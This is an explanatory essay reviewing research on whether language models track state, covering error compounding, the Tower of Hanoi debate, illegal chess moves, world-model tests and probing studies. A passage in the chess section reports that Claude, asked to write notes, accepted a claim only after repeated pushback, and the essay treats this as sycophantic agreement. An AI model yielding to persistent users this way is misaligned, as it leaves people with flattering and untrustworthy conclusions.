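Tracing a program includes keeping track of the current line, so this help did part of the task. It was a small part here, because the next command is always on the next line. In a program with branches, the next line depends on the variables, so supplying it would reveal the result of every condition.

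A bigger problem with the 90% figure is that, according to the blog post, the correct values also went back into the trace after each command. If so, the model started every update from the right state, and 90% accuracy would mean that it got one update in ten wrong. At that rate, a model that had to continue from its own values would complete 128 updates without an error about once in 700,000 attempts. If the model did carry its own values from start to finish, 90% would mean that it got about 99.92% of the updates right.

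The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model has learned the rule for simultaneous assignment, but much weaker evidence that it can carry a state through 128 steps. A version that supplied the commands but left the model's own values in place would test the second claim properly.

### How small errors add up

Even a very reliable process fails often if it has enough steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. For 100 steps, 99% accuracy per step gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, while 99.9% gives 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length H at which the chance of success falls to s:

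H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, the length is 69 steps for the first model and 693 for the second. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two models.

A decline in accuracy with length therefore can't show on its own whether a model has the right rules. Suppose one model has all the rules but makes a random slip once in a hundred steps. Another lacks the rule for an unusual case that comes up equally often, and always gets it wrong. Both will complete about 37% of 100-step programs. To tell them apart, a researcher could run the same program several times. The first model's errors will occur at different steps from run to run, while the second model's will recur at the same step.

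The exact shape of the decline is a little more informative. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, compare a real network with an imaginary one that does the task perfectly. The real network's parameters are slightly off, so at each step it gives a little weight to tokens it should ignore. These errors accumulate as the task gets longer, and the network produces a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the task's length c and two other numbers: r, which measures the noise, and q, the number of directions in which a plausible error can go. When q is 2, their formula reduces to

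accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

The table compares this formula, with r set to 0.0001, with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Accumulating error | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays nearly perfect for a while and then drops steeply, even though nothing about the network changes. Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying, using about 200,000 prompts. Their general formula fit the results well in almost every case, unlike one that assumes a constant error rate.

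The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors were erratic, but it fitted again when the prompt prescribed a method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If they are right, the pattern of failures gave evidence about the model's process that a single accuracy figure would not have given. However, the good fits don't establish that their proposed mechanism is right, because they got comparable fits after assuming that errors accumulate more slowly.

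A new multiplication prompt, meant to reduce the noise, had the model label each digit with its place in the number. This raised Flash's accuracy above that of Pro with an ordinary prompt. The commands in permutation tracking look alike, as digits do, so numbering the lines might help the Code World Model keep its place.

### Errors that breed errors

The calculation with pᵗ assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a running total. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn, the model receives one word and adds that word's number to the total. It doesn't need to plan or to remember facts from training.

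Without written reasoning, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the decline.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented histories that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect, while smaller ones did worse than at the start, evidently because of length alone. All the models, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors rose.

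For this measure, an answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. A system that only applied the rule would do equally well after a history of errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models continue the pattern in the text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more. That looks like interference from a prior, since the largest models could apply the rule when the history had no errors. It may also explain part of the drop in CTE-Bench, where models did much worse after seeing their own earlier predictions.

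Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. But their reasoning also didn't refer to the earlier answers, and removing the history helped ordinary models too. The Qwen3 models may therefore have avoided the bad totals by adding everything up again.

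Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions that models could do in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't do more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5 would need about 99.99% accuracy per addition to achieve this.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

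The best-known debate about failures on long tasks concerns an Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made each one gradually harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

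Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but it and the other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Including a recursive program for the solution in the prompt made almost no difference, even though the model then only had to trace the program and write down its moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning and in carrying out logical steps.

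A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can fall steeply as disks are added even if its error rate per move stays constant, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. At a constant error rate, a model with an even chance of making 100 moves without an error would solve 81% of five-disk puzzles, 41% of seven-disk puzzles, 17% of eight-disk puzzles and about 0.1% of ten-disk puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the sharp collapse after a certain number of disks to a limit on how much state a model can track. There may be such a limit, but compounding errors would cause a steep fall without one.

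Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. They see this as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. The result is odd because the shortest twelve-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so the moves can't have been harder. The larger puzzle may have led the model to use a different method. Random slips could also explain the difference, since they would put the first error at very different places from one run to the next.

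Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, published a reply within days, most of it written by Claude Opus. It raised three main objections:

- Models sometimes cut their answers short on purpose. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the list too long.
- The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people had no solution, because the boat held only three, yet the study counted them as failures.
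- When asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The objection about length originally relied on a hard output limit. In a revised version, Lawsen calculates that 64,000 tokens would have been enough for 12 or 13 disks, and argues instead that models stop before they reach the limit.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. This is a good reply, because a model that only stopped early would leave a short list of correct moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a seven-disk puzzle that needs 127 moves. The model was correct up to move 22, then put disk 5 on disk 3. It continued with illegal moves until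 move 63, when it wrote that the puzzle was finished.

They also dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. They replied to the request for a program by saying that such programs are probably in the training data. They are right that this makes a correct program weak evidence, since a model could write a famous program from memory without being able to trace it.

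Two of their other replies are less convincing. They had DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token to rule out unlucky random choices, and it still collapsed at eight disks. But small errors in the network's calculations would remain even without random choices. They also used Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces swap sides, to show that supplying a method doesn't help in other puzzles either. But the method they supplied was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so the models still had to do most of the work of finding a solution.

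### What later tests found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each time from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer can't fully explain the failures.

Raju and Netrapalli gave their three models a rule for which disk to move at each step and relabelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy again fell steeply as the number of moves increased, following their formula. They take this as evidence of accumulating errors rather than a failure of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's results similarly, arguing that the models must know the correct plan because they follow it for many moves, and that they fail in executing it.

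*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for this view. Its system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. In each call, the model received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return one move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other.

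If the model is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes. But voting works only if most errors are slips. A model with a faulty rule would give the same wrong answer every time, and voting would select it. In two separate runs over the same 10,000 steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that the model got wrong both times. A few steps in the full puzzle were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

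So GPT-4.1-mini could apply the strategy in almost any position, and the collapse in longer answers doesn't show that models lack the rule. The experiment is much weaker evidence on whether a model can keep track of the disks through a long answer, because every call began with a written position. It also doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when it received the current position. Gemini had to produce several moves at a time, without votes and apparently without a strategy, so it may have failed at planning rather than execution.

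Compounding errors don't explain the failures in River Crossing as well. A model that was right 99% of the time would complete 11 crossings in about 90% of attempts, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually made its first error around the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen few examples of the puzzle in training. If so, its long runs of correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi may have depended heavily on familiarity. That would be a better reason than the collapse to doubt that it had a general model of such puzzles. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles that use a two-person boat, including the one with three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Those puzzles have much shorter solutions than the 100-pair ones, but very few sequences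 of crossings are safe.

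## Can a model do a task well and still have no coherent model of it?

High accuracy can make a language model look better at a task than it is, just as slips, token limits and awkward formats can make it look worse. If most cases are easy or familiar, a model can get nearly all of them right without representing the task's state, and only its rare mistakes will show this. Chess is the usual example, because its rules are short, training data contains vast numbers of games, and an illegal move is easy to recognise.

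### Illegal moves in chess

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) defines a world model as a lasting, stable internal record of some set of things, which a system can update as they change. The record can leave out details. Alan Turing's chess program of 1949 kept such a record of the board and updated it after every move.

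Marcus argues that language models never form a coherent model of a task. In chess, they play openings well because the same moves appear in many games, but by the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, and the models start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game a reader sent him. OpenAI's o3 tried to make an illegal capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king from attack.

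In the blog post *LLMs aren't world models*, the programmer yosefk (2025) gives a reason why training might not teach a network to track a chess board. The network learns what helps it predict text, and yosefk thinks knowing where the pieces are would help very little. To get away from memorised openings, yosefk plays weak moves that few games contain. One model tried to move a knight that wasn't there at about move 10, and when yosefk tried again in August 2025, the model lost track of the board by move 9.

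The claim about training seems wrong. After the opening, nearly every position is new, and the possible moves depend on where the pieces are, so a network that tracked the pieces would predict the next move much better. In an old counterexample, Nicholas Carlini, a casual player, found that GPT-4 couldn't get through a game against him without a few illegal moves but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could beat him, so training on text can evidently produce either result.

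### How often models play illegal moves in 2026

ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* lists the share of each model's moves that were legal on the first attempt. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Legal moves | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 99.8% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 99.5% | 61 |
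| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 98.2% | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, high | April 2026 | 97.2% | 38 |
| GPT-5.5, none | April 2026 | 93.1% | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 53.8% | 369 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 99.6% | 118 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.9% | 204 |

Small error rates still add up over a game. If a model makes 40 moves and its errors are independent, a legal-move rate of 99.5% gives it an 82% chance of playing only legal moves, and a rate of 98.2% gives it a 48% chance.

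These figures are weaker evidence about state tracking than they seem, because ChessBenchLLM shows the model the current position before every move, both as a compact code and as a board drawn in text. The model doesn't have to remember where the pieces are. An illegal move means it misread the position or misapplied a rule, so the test is like asking for the result of one line of code when the variables' values are given.

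A model that sees only a list of moves has to reconstruct the board, as a person does when playing blindfold. This is a much better test of whether it can track the state, but a harder task than most human players attempt. *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a post on the chess site Lichess, attributes most bad play to bad prompting, and its author built a system that supplies memory and enforces legal moves.

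GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is the hardest case for Marcus. It doesn't write out any reasoning, and no collection of games could cover most of the positions that came up after the opening, yet 99.6% of its moves were legal, so it must have used the position in some way.

### Listing the legal moves

If a model's main problem is working out which moves are legal, giving it a list of them should help a lot. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two models at low reasoning settings. Normally, a model could request the board or the list before it moved. The researchers also tried a version that always supplied the list and one that never did. In each version, the model played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. A score of 100 means it won every game, and 50 means it won and lost equally often.

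| Model | List on request | List always supplied | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 61.7 | 68.3 | 36.7 |
| o4-mini | 73.3 | 93.3 | 86.7 |

Grok 3 Mini did much worse without the list of legal moves, as one would expect if it couldn't reliably find them itself. But o4-mini improved when it always had the list and also when it could never get it, so part of its trouble was probably making requests in the required format. The samples are also small enough that turning four losses into wins would raise a score by 13 points.

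A larger effect comes from ChessBench, a different site from ChessBenchLLM. According to *ChessBench* (2026), a set of notes about the site, Claude Opus went from 8% legal moves to 73% when it received the list of legal moves. Copying a move from a list doesn't require knowing where the pieces are, so something else must have caused the 27% of moves that were still illegal, and it may also have caused many of the illegal moves Claude Opus made without the list. This weakens the notes' claim that the comparison is the decisive test of whether models keep track of the board. The 8% is also hard to reconcile with ChessBenchLLM's figure of about 95% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 without reasoning.

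Claude wrote the notes. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) explains that Claude first disputed the claim and accepted it only after repeated pushback. Its agreement is weak support for the claim because language models readily agree with persistent users.

The notes also report ChessBench's coherence score, which multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal one. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810 but had the highest playing strength on the site. This counts against the notes' claim that weak play simply results from losing track of the board.

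The chess argument is strongest against older models that had to play from a list of moves. It shows that they couldn't reliably keep track of the board, but not that they had no representation of it at all. Without one, even a moderately high rate of legal moves in unfamiliar positions would be hard to explain.

### Testing states instead of single moves

A network can also make legal moves without tracking the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board at all, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

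Their alternative is to test whether a network recognises when two sequences lead to the same state and when they don't. Consider a town with four junctions and three two-way streets:

```
A       B
|       |
C ----- D
```

Suppose a driver starts at A. The directions "south, east" lead to D, and so do "south, east, north, south", which add a trip to B and back. Because both routes end at the same place, the same directions must be possible after each. If a model allows "west" after the short route but not after the long one, it is treating one junction as two. Vafa and colleagues call this a failure of compression.

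The route "south, north" leads back to A, while "south, east, north" leads to B. The only possible next move from either junction is south, so a test of the next move can't show whether the network distinguishes the two. The junctions differ in the move after that. "South, east" is possible from A, but from B it would take the driver off the map. A network that allows it after both routes has failed to distinguish the junctions.

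The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two different states in a system of this kind, some sequence of moves separates them. That sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the problem.

This leads to two measures, one of which has two parts:

- **Compression** is the share of cases in which the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that reach the same state.
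- **Distinction** compares the continuations that separate two different states with those that the network treats as separating them. Recall is the share of the real ones that the network finds, and precision is the share of the network's own that are real.

A network gives every possible move some probability, so the researchers count a move as allowed only if its probability is above 1%.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

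The researchers applied the test to networks they had trained on directions between places in Manhattan. Their map of the city had 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "east" and "north". One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

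All three networks could give directions. Nearly 100% of their predicted next turns were possible, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest. To test the effect of detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's next turn with another possible turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% chance per turn | Valid routes, 10% chance per turn |
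|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The network seems to have failed on nearly every route that had a detour. The shortest routes average roughly 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects only about a third of them, and the fall from 99% to 69% is nearly that large. A driver with even a rough map could usually recover from one wrong turn.

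Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each network's directions. They started with the real junctions and added a false street only when a route would otherwise have been impossible. Even the network trained on random walks produced a map full of streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

The researchers tested whether a network with the right map could produce this result by making occasional random errors. They took correct routes and introduced random errors at the rate at which the network made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the network's was. This is good evidence against random errors, although a network could still have a mostly correct map and make its errors at particular kinds of junction. For example, the network trained on shortest routes did worse on compression at junctions with more two-way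 streets.

The cut-off may exaggerate the incoherence. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after one route and checked every turn after the other. A pair would count as a failure if the probability of a single turn fell from 1.1% to 0.9%. The researchers tried other settings, but the cut-off matters less for the detour results, which depend only on the turns the network chose. The detours are therefore the strongest evidence in the study. They count against the networks trained on shortest routes having a useful map, but they suggest that the network trained on random walks had a fairly useful one, despite its compression score of 0.50.

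### Othello and seating puzzles

The study also tested two existing Othello networks. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall. The one trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 on the same three measures. This shows that a network of this kind can pass the test, and it supports the one case that Marcus accepts as a solid attempt to show a full internal model.

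Experts rarely play bad moves, so a network trained on their games might represent a move as legal and still give it a probability below 1%. It would then fail the test because it predicts how experts play, rather than because it misrepresents the board. But expert preferences can't explain why the network also made illegal moves when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. With a 10% chance of replacement at each move, only 5% of its games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the other network.

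The researchers tested general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The puzzles give statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", and a state is the set of arrangements still possible given those statements. When the statements fixed everyone's seat, GPT-4 always answered correctly, and Llama 3 70B did so 98% of the time. When the statements left some seats undecided, the models had to judge whether a new statement was possible. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 110B.

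These low scores are weaker evidence than the taxi results. For each pair of starting statements, the researchers tried five further statements and counted a failure if the model's two judgements differed for any of them. A model that made random mistakes in 16% of its judgements would give matching answers for a given statement about 73% of the time, and for all five about 21% of the time, which is GPT-4's score. Repeating the same questions would help show whether GPT-4 was making random mistakes or really treated the same state differently. All eight models in this test date from 2024 or earlier.

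### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

A network might have a good internal model that simple predictions don't reveal. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this by giving a network a small amount of data for a new task and checking what it predicts for other inputs. If it has learned the right states, it should give the same answer for two inputs that lead to the same state, and should usually be able to give different answers for two that lead to different states.

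In their main example, a network learned to accurately predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, including systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained it a little further to give the force on a planet, which Newton's law says is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's answers were poor, and the formulas that best described them looked nothing like Newton's law and changed depending on which data the researchers used.

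The researchers conclude that the network had learned a collection of shortcuts instead of one compact model. The changing formulas are the best evidence, since a network that had learned one faulty law should make the same kind of mistake everywhere. But a search for formulas can also give different results when the predictions are noisy.

The missing law of force is weaker evidence against a coherent model. Kepler could predict orbits accurately from their shapes, long before Newton explained them. The simulations also left out the planets' pull on each other, so the network only had to predict planets orbiting a sun. It could have learned a model of where planets are and how they move without learning anything about force. That would be a model of the task it was trained on, though a poor basis for physics.

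The study found a similar limit in Othello, where networks tended to group together boards that had the same legal next moves. In the four-junction town, that would mean treating A and B as one place because south is the only way out of both. Such a network would represent only part of the state and would do well until it had to look more than one step ahead.

### Chess networks against a hostile opponent

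In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small networks on chess games and had each one play Black against an opponent that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. A network counts as sound only if it never makes an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves.

None of the 24 networks was sound. One trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the moves to which the network assigned the highest probability. The rate rose to 67% when White moved at random and to 97% with the hostile opponent. A test on ordinary games would have made this network look much more reliable than it was.

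But soundness is a very strict standard. Suppose White has 30 legal moves to choose from at each of 70 turns, and the network would play an illegal move in one position out of 500, at random. White can search 2,100 positions for one that causes an error, and the chance that there is none is only about 1.5%. A network that is right 99.8% of the time would lose nearly every game to an illegal move. The result refutes the claim that the network has a perfect model of chess, but doesn't measure how good its model is.

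Larger training sets reduced illegal moves. A network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 11% of games against random play, compared with 82% for one trained on 500,000 high-quality games. Balogh and Jelasity also found that, in most of the networks, the board positions that probes could recover didn't affect the next move, which suggests that a network can encode the board without using that information.

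### Right outputs with wrong states

In program tracing, the equivalent problem is a correct output from a model that gets the intermediate values wrong. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this called REval. The model has to predict whether a given line will run, what value a variable will have after it, which line will run next and what the program will output. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, averaged 44.4% accuracy, and only 10.3 out of 100 on a separate score for whether their answers were consistent with each other.

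Low accuracy probably explains much of that low consistency. A model that got each of four questions right 44% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 4% of the time. The interesting cases are those where a model gets the output right but the state wrong.

We can use the 2026 study of exact outputs and loop states to estimate the minimum rate of these cases in newer models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 31 points higher on the outputs of longer runs than on the variables after the loop, so in at least 31% of those runs it got the output right but the variables wrong. For GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning, the same calculation gives at least 13.5%. In PLSemanticsBench, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for final values and full traces was even larger, partly because full traces are much longer.

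Whether such an answer is suspicious depends on which value is wrong. The program that adds 1, 2 and 3 and then subtracts 1 prints 5. A model that gives 5 as the output but 4 as the final value of `i` may have used a formula for the sum and then made a mistake about the counter. The two answers are compatible because the final value of `i` doesn't affect the output.

If the model instead says that `total` is 7 after the loop but still gives 5 as the output, its answers conflict, because following the program's rules from 7 would give 7 − 1 = 6. The 5 might have come from recall or from a separate, correct calculation. Tests would be more informative if they reported these conflicts separately from errors in variables that don't affect the output.

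### Which objections survive?

The networks in the taxi, orbit and hostile chess studies each learned only one task, and most were small. The taxi networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the chess networks had 86 million. Their failures therefore don't show that a large language model will fail in the same way. But a single example is enough to show that nearly perfect predictions don't guarantee a coherent model, and that would remain true even if larger models turned out to be coherent.

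Coherence also comes in degrees. The network trained on random walks failed half of the compression tests, yet it could find its way after almost any detour. When the chance of a detour rose to 75% at each turn, 74% of its routes were still valid. It makes little sense to say that this network has no model of Manhattan just because its model isn't perfect. But anyone who claims that a network has a partial model should be able to say what that model helps it do. If the network handled detours no better than one that had only memorised routes, the argument would fail.

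A network could also have a good model of only part of its task, like Yetman's map of Toronto that has only the highways right. This doesn't describe the networks trained on shortest routes very well. Someone who knows a few neighbourhoods can take a wrong turn in one of them and recover, but these networks usually failed after a single wrong turn. They seem to have learned more about routes than about places. The language models in the seating puzzles could still have a partial model, since nobody has shown that their inconsistent answers were more than slips.

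A similar test for tracing could settle more of the dispute. Suppose one program opens with `x = 2` followed by `x = x * 3`, and another with `x = 10` followed by `x = x - 4`, so that both leave `x` at 6. A researcher could add the same unfamiliar code to each and ask the model for the output several times, with and without written reasoning. If the model tracks the state, its answers should agree apart from occasional slips. Even a model with a faulty rule should make the same mistake after both openings. If its answers kept differing when the openings were this simple, and it could give the value of `x` correctly after each, it would be hard to maintain that it was using even a partial model of the program to produce them. If the answers agreed across many such pairs, including pairs chosen to make the model fail, a sceptic would have to explain how a model without the state could treat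 such different openings as equivalent.

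## Do the errors agree with what researchers find inside the network?

Researchers who can record a network's inner activity can look for its state directly instead of inferring it from its answers. They can then check whether the network makes errors where they would expect its internal process to fail. Most of this work uses small networks or open models from 2025 or earlier, because outsiders can't inspect the inner activity of closed models.

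### Reading a state with a probe

In 2023, Jin and Rinard trained a network with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. The programs use five commands, such as `move` and `turnLeft`. Each training example gave five starting grids, the grids the program turned them into, and then the program itself. The training data therefore never included the robot's position partway through a program, yet by the end of training the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

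As the network wrote each program, researchers used probes to try to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The simplest probe scored 63.2% and the most complex 82.3%. The higher score isn't necessarily better evidence that the network tracks the robot, because the network might merely store the commands so far, and a complex probe could learn to work out their effects.

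Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands mean. They kept the recorded activity, worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings, and trained new probes to read those positions. If the activity held only a list of commands, the new probes would score as well as the original ones. Scores fell by 2 to 6 points when they swapped the meanings of left and right turns, and by 6 to 12 points when they gave every command the meaning of a different one.

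The drop is good evidence that the activity contained more than a list of commands. How much more is less clear, because the most complex probe still scored 76.1% after the larger change. The study also doesn't show whether the network used the robot's position to choose its next command. Probe scores and the share of correct programs rose together in the second half of training, but many things improve together as a network trains.

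### Replacing activity to test for use

Activation patching is a common way to test whether a network uses some piece of information. Suppose two inputs describe the same series of shuffles except for the first shuffle, so the objects end up in different orders. The researcher runs the network on both inputs and saves its activity from the first input. They then rerun the second input, overwriting part of the network's activity with the saved activity. If the answer changes to the one for the first input, the overwritten part carried information that the network uses.

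The usual measure is

share restored = (D₍patched₎ − D₍second₎) / (D₍first₎ − D₍second₎)

where D is the log probability of the first input's answer minus that of the second's. A value of 1 means that the patch restored the first answer completely, and 0 means that it had no effect.

A game board that a probe can read from a network does not always affect the network's next move. It did in the Othello network, but not in most of Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks.

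### Two ways to follow a shuffle

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of networks' errors with their inner workings. It uses permutation tracking, the shuffling task that the Code World Model failed on long sequences, with three or five objects. The researchers trained networks, mostly copies of the 12-layer Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 shuffles. Each network had to give the order of the objects after every shuffle. Its answers didn't go back into its input, so it couldn't use them as notes.

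Before looking inside, the researchers described four algorithms that a network might learn.

| Algorithm | How it works | Layers needed for 100 shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Each layer applies one more shuffle to the current order | About 100 |
| All at once | A fixed number of layers handles the whole sequence | The same for any length |
| Tree | Each layer joins neighbouring blocks of shuffles into blocks twice as long | 7 |
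| Parity and tree | Early layers work out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a tree works out the rest | About 7 |

The tree works because shuffles can be grouped in any way that keeps their order. The first layer computes the combined effect of each pair, the next layer computes the effect of each group of four, and so on, so seven layers cover 128 shuffles.

A network can use parity as a shortcut. Any shuffle can be built from swaps of two objects, and the number of swaps is always odd or always even for a given shuffle. Two odd shuffles together make an even one. Both shuffles in the five-variable program described earlier are odd, so the final order must be even, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. A network can rule out those orders by counting the odd shuffles, without tracking where any object is.

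The tree and the parity method should fail differently when a sequence gets too long. A network that uses only the tree will lose the whole order at once, so its wrong answers will have the right parity only by chance, which is 40% of the time with three objects (two of the five wrong orders) and about half the time with five. A network that computes parity separately may still get it right after it loses the rest of the order, so nearly all its wrong answers should have the right parity.

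Li, Guo and Andreas found that their networks nearly always learned one of these two methods. At each deeper layer, probes could read the final order for much longer sequences, as expected from the tree method. Parity was readable from the early layers in some networks, but only at the last layer or not at all in others. Patching sorted the networks into the same two groups. The parity networks also had attention heads (components that select which earlier tokens to draw on) that concentrated on odd shuffles. With three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd shuffles at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the closest match in a tree network.

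The errors matched what the researchers found inside the networks. Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to roughly the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy fell steeply. The researchers recorded the length at which accuracy dropped below 98% for the exact order and for parity. The two lengths were the same in tree networks, but in parity networks, accuracy on parity stayed above 98% at lengths where accuracy on the exact order had already fallen below it.

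The match was good enough that in later experiments the researchers sorted networks by their errors alone, after 10,000 training steps. But short sequences wouldn't have been enough to tell the networks apart. When they trained five GPT-2 networks on gradually longer sequences, all five were perfect at 25 shuffles. Only the two that learned the tree could then handle 50, while the other three had learned the parity method.

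The errors alone also couldn't have identified the tree, because a network that worked step by step would lose parity and order together too. Success at 100 shuffles rules out a network that applies one shuffle per layer, since 12 layers would handle only about 12. But the researchers needed patching and probes to distinguish the tree from a method that handles all the shuffles at once. They warn that even these results are necessary but not sufficient to show that the network uses a particular algorithm.

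Two training runs that differed only in the order of their data could produce networks that use different methods. An error pattern in one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even one with the same design.

### State tracking without simulation

Neither method follows the shuffles one at a time. In its third layer, for example, a tree network holds the combined effect of shuffles 33 to 40, whatever the order was before them. It doesn't work out the order after shuffle 40 from the order after shuffle 39.

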